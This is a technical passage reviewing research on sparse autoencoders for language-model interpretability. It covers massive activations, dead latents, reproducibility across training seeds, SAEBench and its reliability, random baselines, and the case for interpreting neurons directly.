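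One study trained up to five TopK autoencoders per model with different seeds, each with 64 active latents and four times as many latents as the residual stream has dimensions. On GPT-2 small, about 47 of the 50 most important latents did not recur in another run, compared with about 27 expected for 50 latents picked at random. Latents partly aligned with the dominant direction made up only about 1% of the live dictionary, but they were about 63 of the 64 active latents on GPT-2's longest activation vectors.

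The severity of this problem depends partly on how latents are ranked. When a latent's activation is replaced with another positive value it takes elsewhere, rather than with zero, 83% of GPT-2's top 50 recur. Leaving the first position out of the loss used for ranking raised the share from 5.5% to 70%, with no retraining. The low recurrence on GPT-2 therefore comes more from the ranking than from the dictionary. On Pythia-1.4B, however, only 27.5% of the top 50 recurred even when activations were replaced with positive values.

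### Adding an L1 penalty to TopK

An L1 penalty can break the tie between these solutions. In the example above, the single aligned latent has an activation of 100, while each pair's activations sum to 167. More generally, when decoder directions have length 1, the activations that rebuild a vector exactly can't sum to less than the vector's length. The sum equals that length only if every active latent's decoder direction points along the vector.

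Delisle and Tan therefore added $\beta\sum_i f_i$ to the TopK loss on GPT-2 small and trained five seeds at each value of β:

| β | Top 50 shared | L0 | FVU outside dominant direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4% | 64.0 | 0.1394 |
| 0.03 | 14.8% | 64.0 | 0.1389 |
| 0.1 | 52.1% | 63.8 | 0.1387 |
| 0.3 | 94.9% | 63.5 | 0.1387 |

The simple explanation accounts for only part of this result. If it were complete, one aligned latent would have replaced the partly aligned ones. Instead, the number of partly aligned latents rose from 65 to about 1,300 per run, and they still made up 73% of the top 50. However, 72% of them now recurred across separate runs, up from 3%. The penalty seems to constrain the solution as a whole, not just the one direction.

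The right weight also depends on the setup. In a separate set of ten GPT-2 runs with clipped gradients, β = 0.3 switched off almost every latent, and L0 fell to 0.05. On Pythia-1.4B, β = 0.1 raised sharing from 10% to 94% with little harm. Setting β = 10, however, cut L0 to 8 and more than doubled the error outside the dominant direction, so a high sharing rate alone doesn't show that an autoencoder is good.

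Other training methods fit the same pattern. Plain L1 autoencoders shared 95% to 100% of their top 50 in all eight models tested. BatchTopK and a version of JumpReLU had much the same problem as TopK. Gated autoencoders, which penalise the gate but not the size of the activation, ranged from 11% to 99%, and penalising the size as well raised the figure for GPT-2 from 11% to 98%. Newer methods dropped the size penalty because it shrinks activations, but these results suggest that a small penalty is worth keeping where one direction dominates.

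### Removing the direction before training

The other remedy changes the activations instead of the training loss. Delisle and Tan subtract the mean from every vector, find the dominant direction, and remove each vector's component along it. They train the autoencoder on what remains. When they use the trained autoencoder, they add the removed component and the mean back to its reconstruction, because the language model depends on them.

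| Language model | Whole dictionary shared | Top 50 shared | Top 50 shared after removal | Fall in error outside the direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 48% | 6% | 99.5% | 33.9% |
| GPT-2 small | 47% | 5.5% | 73% | 2.2% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 63% | 6% | 92% | 1.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% | 39.5% | 94.5% | 4.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 58% | 87% | 93.5% | 1.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 58% | 92% | 94.5% | 0.8% |

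When the reconstructions replaced the original activations, prediction loss rose 44% less with the new method on Qwen-2.5-7B and 1% to 11% less on the other models. The comparison slightly favours the new method because it stores one extra number per token. With 63 active latents instead of 64 to offset this, it kept 99% of its improvement in reconstruction on Qwen and 68% to 80% on three other models.

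The problem is absent or mild in some models and layers. The two Gemma 2 models have the least dominant directions, and their important latents recurred without a remedy. At the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, the dominant direction accounts for only 11% of the variance, and 96% of the top 50 latents were already shared. Llama 3.1 8B is an intermediate case because its massive activations occur at the start-of-text marker, so the affected latents are active almost nowhere else.

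Removal barely improves the rest of the dictionary. The share of all latents that recur stayed between 44% and 68%, and the accuracy of classifiers built on 20 latents changed by less than one percentage point on average. The main benefits are better reconstruction on the worst-affected models and a trustworthy ranking. Someone who needs only the ranking can get most of that benefit from an existing dictionary by excluding every latent whose squared cosine similarity to the dominant direction is 0.01 or more. This excludes at most 4% of live latents, and 77.5% to 96% of the new top 50 recur.

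### How latents die and how researchers revive them

A latent that is never active gets no gradient from the reconstruction loss, so it tends to stay dead. The problem is worst in wide dictionaries. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents were dead when they took no countermeasures.

The earliest remedy for dead latents in autoencoders trained on language models was resampling. Bricken and colleagues periodically looked for latents that had not activated for many steps, and reset their encoder rows to match inputs that the autoencoder was reconstructing badly. The reset latents then activate on at least those inputs, so training can adjust them.

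A low count of dead latents is weak evidence of a good dictionary, because a latent can be alive but useless. The same team found a cluster of latents that were active on only about one token in 10 million, and almost none of them were interpretable. In a replication published alongside the paper, Neel Nanda found no dead latents, but more than half were active on fewer than one token in 10,000, and nearly all of those had the same encoder direction.

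The auxiliary loss that Gao and colleagues add to TopK trains dead latents on $\mathbf{e} = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}$, the error that the active latents leave. The program takes the dead latents with the highest pre-activations and computes the vector $\hat{\mathbf{e}}$ that the decoder would output from those alone. The full loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \alpha\,\|\mathbf{e}-\hat{\mathbf{e}}\|^2 ,$$

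where α is a small weight. In the background's worked example, the error was (0.2, 0.1, 0.2). Suppose a dead latent has the direction (0, 1, 0) and a pre-activation of 0.05, too low for the top $k$. Then $\hat{\mathbf{e}}$ is (0, 0.05, 0), and the derivative of the auxiliary error with respect to the latent's activation is −2 × (0.1 − 0.05) = −0.1. Gradient descent therefore raises the activation until the latent can compete for a place. The extra term adds only about 10% to the cost of training.

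Initialisation also affects how many latents die. Gao and colleagues start each encoder row parallel to its latent's decoder direction, so that a latent responds from the start to the direction it would add to the reconstruction. The two directions can then diverge during training. In a test with 2 million latents on GPT-2 small, this initialisation and the auxiliary loss accounted for most of the fall in dead latents. With both, only 7% of the 16 million latents in the GPT-4 autoencoder were dead.

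### Latents that start out dead

These methods treat dead latents as a training problem, but *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) shows that in some models most latents are dead before the first training step. The cause is a second kind of extreme value, a dimension that is large on every token. Suppose one dimension is always about 1,000 while the others vary by about 1. A latent with an encoder weight of −0.01 on that dimension gets about −10 from it on every token and never activates, while a latent with a weight of +0.01 activates on every token.

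If $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ is the mean activation vector and the biases start at zero, a latent's pre-activation is

$$z_i = \mathbf{w}_i\cdot\boldsymbol{\mu} + \mathbf{w}_i\cdot(\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol{\mu}) .$$

The first part is a fixed shift, and only the second depends on the text. For random encoder rows of length 1 in $n$ dimensions, the shifts vary between latents with a standard deviation of $\|\boldsymbol{\mu}\|/\sqrt{n}$. The second part varies between tokens with a standard deviation of about $\|\boldsymbol{\sigma}\|/\sqrt{n}$, where $\boldsymbol{\sigma}$ lists the standard deviation of each dimension. Among 100,000 tokens, the largest fluctuation should be about 4.26 standard deviations. A latent whose shift is further below zero than that never activates. The expected share of such latents is

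$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{4.26}{\gamma}\right), \qquad \gamma = \frac{\|\boldsymbol{\mu}\|}{\|\boldsymbol{\sigma}\|} ,$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. TopK sets a higher bar. With 64 places for 8,192 latents, a latent must also compete with the highest shifts in the dictionary, and the share that never gets a place is roughly $\Phi(2.42 - 4.26/\gamma)$. At γ = 5, the two formulas give 20% and 94%. At γ = 15, they give 39% and 98%.

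Simon and colleagues tested these predictions on untrained autoencoders at 454 layers of 19 models for language, images, proteins and genomes. The rank correlation between γ and the share of dead latents was 0.82 for latents that never rise above zero and 0.89 for those that never reach the top $k$. The formula predicts too many dead latents where activations have unusually large fluctuations, which occasionally activate a latent that would otherwise be dead.

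Training revives some of these dead latents. On synthetic data with γ = 20, latents that were dead only because other latents had larger pre-activations recovered within about 200,000 steps. Latents with negative pre-activations could not recover until the autoencoder's bias had learned the mean, and at γ of 30 or more, 75% to 90% of latents were still dead after 2 million steps. The auxiliary loss prevents some more latents from dying during training, but it does not help the bias learn the mean faster. It also gives no gradient to latents with negative pre-activations, because it first applies a ReLU to the dead latents.

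Starting the decoder bias $\mathbf{b}_d$ at the centre of the activation vectors removes the shift. This cut the share of latents that were dead before training from 83% to almost none on the protein model ESM3, and from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structure. On ESM3, a centred dictionary of 2,048 latents also captured 100 of 187 biological concepts, compared with 73 for an uncentred one four times as wide.

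Language models need this remedy less. The team managed to train autoencoders without dead latents on every language model for which it ran full training, although up to a third of latents started dead at GPT-2's worst layer. Gao et al. and Bricken et al. had already started their biases at the centre, which may partly explain the low counts of dead latents in Gao et al. The study doesn't explain the 65% of latents that died in the widest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary, because its own dictionaries for real models had only 8,192 latents. Centring also can't stop latents from dying during training. On an image model, a strong L1 penalty killed about 80% of latents even though none had started dead.

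### Consequences for filtering and normalising

The two kinds of extreme value need different treatment. A constant offset adds no variance, so it doesn't affect the FVU, but it can kill latents. Massive activations add a lot of variance, even though most vectors don't contain them.

Extreme activation values can also increase the number of dead latents when activations are centred on the mean. If 1% of tokens have a value of 1,000 in some dimension and the rest have 0, the mean is 10, and subtracting it shifts the ordinary tokens from 0 to -10. At one layer of ModernBERT, a text model, centring on the mean raised the share of latents that start dead from 55% to 89%. Simon and colleagues therefore centre on the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the vectors, because a few extreme vectors hardly move it. This reduced the share to zero.

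Dropping the first position of each context, or all special tokens, works for some models and not for others. Delisle and Tan measured the dominant direction's share again after each step:

| Language model | All tokens | Without first position | Also without special tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 76.5% | 66.7% | 14.9% |
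| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |

The result even depends on the tokeniser's settings. Without the start-of-text marker, dropping the first position lowered Llama's share only from 98% to 91%, so a team should measure the share on its own filtered data instead of copying another team's rule.

Filtering by length removes extreme vectors from the training data wherever they occur, but the autoencoder then can't reconstruct them accurately. In a test on GPT-2 small, training only on vectors up to ten times the median length barely changed the error on ordinary vectors. But when the autoencoder's reconstructions replaced every vector, including the long ones, the language model's prediction loss was 5.32, compared with 4.11 for an autoencoder trained without filtering. Users of a filtered autoencoder should therefore leave vectors above the cutoff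 unchanged. On Qwen-2.5-7B, filtering raised the error on ordinary vectors, measured outside the dominant direction, from 0.28 to 0.34.

On Qwen-2.5-7B, rescaling each vector separately raised the error outside the direction from 0.32 to 0.47, while removing the direction lowered it to 0.20. Whitening, which gives every direction equal variance, also lowered it to 0.20 but raised the total error to 2.4 times that of the untreated autoencoder. Whitening is more clearly useful when centring fails because nearly all the variance lies in a few directions. On the genome model Evo1, 73% of latents still started dead after centring, and whitening reduced that to zero.

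For a new language model, the simplest sensible start is to set the bias to the geometric median and exclude the special tokens. If one direction still holds most of the variance, the evidence favours removing that direction before training rather than filtering out vectors by length, because the autoencoder can then process every vector.

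## Repeated runs, benchmarks and baselines

A low reconstruction error doesn't show that a second training run would produce the same latents, that the latents help with any task, or that they depend on anything the language model has learned. Researchers need to test each of these separately.

### How many latents recur

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose trained TopK autoencoders on the same vectors in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They compared runs with the matching test described earlier, which uses encoder rows and decoder directions. Two runs with 131,072 latents on an MLP of Llama 3 8B shared 30% of their latents, and two with 32,768 latents on an MLP of Pythia-160M shared 42%.

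Some of the remaining latents have matches in additional runs. With nine seeds on Pythia-160M, about 35% of a run's latents appeared in no other run. This share fell slowly as the number of seeds increased, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero, so some latents would probably never recur.

A latent with no close match in another run can still have a clear meaning. In one run, a latent responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its description predicted with 87% accuracy where it activated. The latent paired with it in the other run had a cosine similarity with it of only 0.10 and a vague description about characters inside longer words. A single run therefore misses some concepts that another run finds.

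Paulo and Belrose found that sharing fell with a wider dictionary or more active latents and rose with longer training. They recommend treating a dictionary as one useful way to divide up the activation space rather than a complete list of the model's features. They learned from Google DeepMind that every autoencoder in the first Gemma suite started from the same seed, so latents that match across that suite may do so partly for this reason.

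### Recurring subspaces

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how often each latent recurs across training runs. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and 64 active. For each latent in one run, they counted how many of the other 95 runs had a decoder direction with cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. They call a latent stable if it recurs in at least 95% of the runs and unstable if it recurs in at most 5%.

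On average, a latent recurred in about 75% of the other runs. This figure is much higher than 30% or 42%, but it comes from a different language model, a narrower dictionary and a rule that ignores the encoder rows. About 52% of the latents were stable and 10% were unstable.

Removing stable latents damaged reconstruction and next-token prediction far more than removing unstable ones, even though the team removed four unstable latents for every stable one. They used this ratio because unstable latents were active less often, on 0.18% of tokens on average compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and it more than made up for the difference. Unstable latents tended to respond to spelling. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their descriptions, compared with 11% for stable latents, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32% respectively. A typical unstable latent responded to words starting with "Tor",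 and a typical stable one to "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose.

A latent's importance is a poor guide to whether it will recur across runs. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports a rank correlation of only 0.11 to 0.19 between importance and reproducibility, and finds that the most important latents are the least reproducible when one direction dominates the variance.

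Gerasimov and colleagues argue that many unstable latents are different descriptions of the same region of the activation space. Suppose some activation vectors lie in a plane. One run learns three latents in the plane at 0°, 120° and 240°, and another learns three at 60°, 180° and 300°. Either set can reconstruct every vector in the plane exactly, with at most two latents active. But the closest directions from the two runs are 60° apart, a cosine similarity of 0.5, so the runs share no latents.

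One test used synthetic data with 100 features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features confined to one plane. Latents for the other 80 features recurred in nearly every run, while latents for the 20 in the plane recurred only about 25% of the time. In GPT-2, the main dimensions spanned by one run's unstable latents described a second run's unstable latents almost as well as the second run's own main dimensions did.

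This is less reassuring than it may seem. The unstable directions effectively fill about 500 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for an equal number of stable ones, and any two 500-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional space must share at least 232 dimensions. Researchers also can't infer what any single latent in a subspace means from the fact that the subspace recurs.

### Stability depends on the training method

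These are results from the same layer of GPT-2, with 16,384 latents:

| Method | L0 | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| Hierarchical TopK | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |

Hierarchical TopK trains one dictionary to work at several values of $k$. BatchTopK gave almost the same results as TopK.

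As with the dominant direction, an L1 penalty can favor one dictionary over another that reconstructs equally well. In the example of the plane, if most vectors point along 0°, 120° or 240°, the penalty for those vectors is twice as large with the second run's latents as with the first run's.

Longer training helps only up to a point. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained for up to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share levelled off at about 8%. Reproducibility can also take much longer to improve than reconstruction. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu trained autoencoders on a tiny transformer that does modular arithmetic. The reconstruction loss stopped improving by the 20th pass over the data, but the decoder directions from different seeds kept growing more alike for over 1,000 passes. Stopping training when the loss flattens may therefore be too early to get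 reproducible latents.

A team with several training runs can combine them into one dictionary. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the decoder directions from many runs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that recurred most often, and trained the resulting dictionary briefly on about 2 million tokens. It had fewer unstable latents than an ordinary dictionary and explained about as much variance. However, the brief training made some of its latents less reproducible, which suggests that less stable directions can be useful for reconstruction.

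### Predicting stability from one run

Training several autoencoders to find the stable latents takes a lot of compute. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for signs of stability within a single run. They trained TopK autoencoders with 8,192 latents on up to 1 billion tokens of Pythia-70M activations, using three seeds for each of three values of $k$. A latent counted as stable if it recurred in the runs with the other two seeds.

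At the end of training, 64% of latents were stable with $k$ = 64, 56% with $k$ = 128 and 3% with $k$ = 256. With $k$ = 256, 69% of the latents were dead, but even among the live ones only about 16% were stable. The residual stream of this model has 512 dimensions, so a code with 256 active latents is hardly sparse, and many different dictionaries can probably reconstruct the vectors equally well.

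The best single predictor of a latent's stability was neighbour crowding, the average cosine similarity between the latent's decoder direction and those of its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Given one stable and one unstable latent, crowding ranked the stable one higher about 82% of the time at $k$ = 64. Activation frequency did so 61% of the time, and a classifier using six statistics 87% of the time. The classifier worked almost as well on larger Pythia models as classifiers trained on those models' own latents.

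Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite, because a crowded region seems to offer more freedom to choose different directions. Crowded latents seem to have matched latents with the same meaning, not just nearby ones. The activations of matched latents had a median correlation of 0.90 across tokens, while the correlation with the next-closest match was almost zero.

A latent that recurs in every run can still be wrong, because too low an L0 can produce wrong latents regardless of the seed. Crowded decoder directions could even be a warning sign, since Chanin and Garriga-Alonso treat similar directions as evidence that several latents contain the same feature.

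All three seed studies on language models also fed the vectors to every run in the same order, so they don't show whether latents would reappear with a new sample of text, or even with the same vectors in a different order.

### SAEBench

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, collected eight measures of autoencoder quality into one benchmark:

| Measure | Procedure | Good result |
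|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Replace activations with reconstructions | The model still predicts text well |
| Automated interpretability | A language model describes a latent, then predicts which texts activate it | The predictions are right |
| Sparse probing | Classify text using one or a few latents | High accuracy |
| Absorption | Check whether a "starts with S" latent misses some S words | Few misses |
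| RAVEL | Copy some latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" | The model places Paris in Japan but still associates it with French |
| Unlearning | Force biology latents to negative values when they activate | The model fails hazardous biology questions but not general ones |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Train a classifier on data where profession and gender go together, then remove the gender latents | The classifier gets better at identifying profession |
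| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Remove the latents most relevant to one class | Only that class's classifier gets worse |

SCR and TPP are demanding tests because they set latents to zero, and the concept disappears only if the researcher has found all the latents that carry it. Steering can change a model's behaviour with just a few of those latents.

The team trained more than 200 autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M, using seven training methods, three widths and L0 values from 20 to 1,000. A better trade-off between reconstruction error and sparsity did not reliably improve results on the other measures. Matryoshka autoencoders reconstructed activations slightly less accurately than the others, but at L0 values between 40 and 200 they did best on five of the eight measures: absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP. Their advantage grew with width.

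Many of the scores depend strongly on L0. Karvonen and colleagues therefore recommend comparing methods across L0 values from 20 to 200, so that a difference in sparsity isn't mistaken for an improvement in the method.

### How much of the score is noise

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* tests six of these evaluations, including a newer version of sparse probing with 113 datasets instead of five. One check was to score the same Gemma Scope dictionary five times, with a different random seed for the evaluation each time. The last column gives the smallest difference between two single scores that would be reliable at the 95% level:

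| Evaluation | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 113 datasets, one latent | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, overall | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Sparse probing, 5 datasets, one latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 0.083 |

The TPP threshold is almost as large as the score. These figures account only for evaluation noise, so comparing two training methods also requires training each one with several seeds.

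SCR and TPP have a worse problem than noise, because both scores fell as the autoencoders trained when researchers removed 500 latents. Taken at face value, this would mean that training makes a dictionary worse. On synthetic data with known features, SCR with many latents removed was negatively correlated with how well the dictionary recovered the true features. The paper recommends against using either measure.

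Even the better measures do not reliably distinguish similar autoencoders. In a test of four variants of the Matryoshka method, with three training seeds each, only seven of 34 scores distinguished the variants beyond chance, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several of the other scores, the best variant was different for each seed. Reconstruction error gives by far the clearest ranking, but a wrong dictionary can have a lower error than a correct one.

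This weakens some of the earlier results. SCR and TPP are two of the five measures on which Matryoshka dictionaries did best, so the evidence for them now comes mainly from absorption, RAVEL and sparse probing. Gerasimov and colleagues' pooled dictionary scored 0.673 on sparse probing and 0.850 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.656 and 0.818 for an ordinary one. If the noise is similar on GPT-2, only the gain in automated interpretability is reliable.

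### Comparison with ordinary probes

A good benchmark score doesn't show that an autoencoder is the best tool for the task. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that other methods beat sparse autoencoders on several of their tasks.

The 113 probing datasets come from Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), who compared latents with ordinary methods in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* They expected latents to help most when data was poor, so they tested classifiers with few training examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, or test data unlike the training data. Latents did better on some datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods and choosing among all of these did not consistently improve on the ordinary methods alone. Latents also seemed useful for spotting badly labelled datasets and misleading correlations, but simple methods without an autoencoder gave similar results.

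Together with Google DeepMind's negative results on harmful prompts, this is good evidence against training an autoencoder just to detect a concept that already has labels. An ordinary probe has an advantage because it is trained on the labels, while the autoencoder is trained without them. The comparison doesn't test whether a dictionary can reveal concepts that nobody thought to label.

### Untrained models and random directions

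An autoencoder that finds what a language model has learned should fail on an untrained model. Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their autoencoder training on a GPT-2 with random weights, and descriptions of the autoencoder's latents could still score highly on automated interpretability. Heap and colleagues (2025) had also found plausible descriptions for latents from untrained transformers.

An untrained transformer still gives each token its own vector, so an autoencoder can learn a latent for that vector. "Responds to the word *tank*" can accurately describe such a latent, even though the model has learned nothing about tanks. The score measures whether a person or a language model can predict a latent's activations, and much of what makes them predictable is in the text itself.

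Reproducibility did distinguish the two models. Many latents from the trained GPT-2 were stable over a wide range of similarity thresholds, but very few from the random one were. The comparison shows that a dictionary with good descriptions needs at least one other check. It covers only one small model, though, and doesn't prove that every stable latent reflects something learned.

Another baseline uses a trained language model but fixes part of the autoencoder at random values. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov and colleagues fixed either the latents' directions or their activation patterns. These autoencoders scored 0.87 on interpretability (compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones), 0.69 on sparse probing (0.72) and 0.73 on editing the model's behaviour (0.72).

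Those results show that the scores depend little on whether an autoencoder has learned the right directions. They don't show that trained dictionaries are random, because the restricted autoencoders could still train their other parts and the language model's activations already contained the concepts. With thousands of latents to choose from, some will line up with a given concept even if their directions are untrained. A paper that reports 0.90 on interpretability should also report what a partly random autoencoder scores on the same activations.

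### The case for neurons

The argument for sparse autoencoders began with polysemantic neurons, and several researchers challenged that starting point in October and November 2026. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that researchers mistook other problems for superposition. He blames poor architecture and weak tools for most of the confusion over the image model in which they first described superposition.

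Neurons in most current language models can have positive or negative activations, so Cammarata counts each neuron's two signs, or poles, separately. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. The estimate depends on what counts as one job and how many weak activations are included. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, by contrast, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, but that paper studied a model with only one layer.

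Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, took more systematic measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through only a few of its many small MLPs, called experts. Setting all but the strongest 7.8% of neuron activations in the chosen experts to zero raised the prediction loss by 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role or one that mattered far more than the others. Given a written description of a neuron, a language model could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire strongly on a passage, but this was a fairly easy test because the comparison passages were random text. When that language model used the description to simulate the neuron token by token, the simulation repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron.

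Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, written for the Anthropic Fellows Program, looked at both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" in two unrelated contexts, helping the model name both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In about 1% or less of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once.

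*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. It also reports that these neurons steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

The main reply so far, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), measured how many neurons 23 models need, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 38% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The Goodfire experiment also left one always-active expert untouched. If that expert is counted, the Qwen model kept about 18% of its active neurons.

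Even so, neurons avoid the seed problem because they are already in the language model, with no second training run whose outcome could vary. Removing the weak neurons also appears to raise the loss less than using an autoencoder does. If the Qwen model's loss were 2 nats, a 2.9% rise would be about 0.06 nats, with the weak neurons removed in every layer at once. Replacing the residual stream at a single layer of Llama 3.1 8B with an autoencoder's reconstructions raised the loss by 0.16 nats. The comparison is rough, because the models differ and the neuron experiment kept 320 expert neurons per layer, while the autoencoder used about 50 latents.

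The work on neurons weakens the case for training an autoencoder on MLP neurons more than the case for training one on the residual stream, because single entries of the residual stream, like those of attention-layer outputs, still have no special meaning. A dictionary can also summarise, in tens of latents, a residual-stream vector that the MLPs of many earlier layers built from thousands of active neurons. To find out whether that summary is as faithful as the longer list of neurons, both would have to be tested on the same model, at the same increase in prediction loss.
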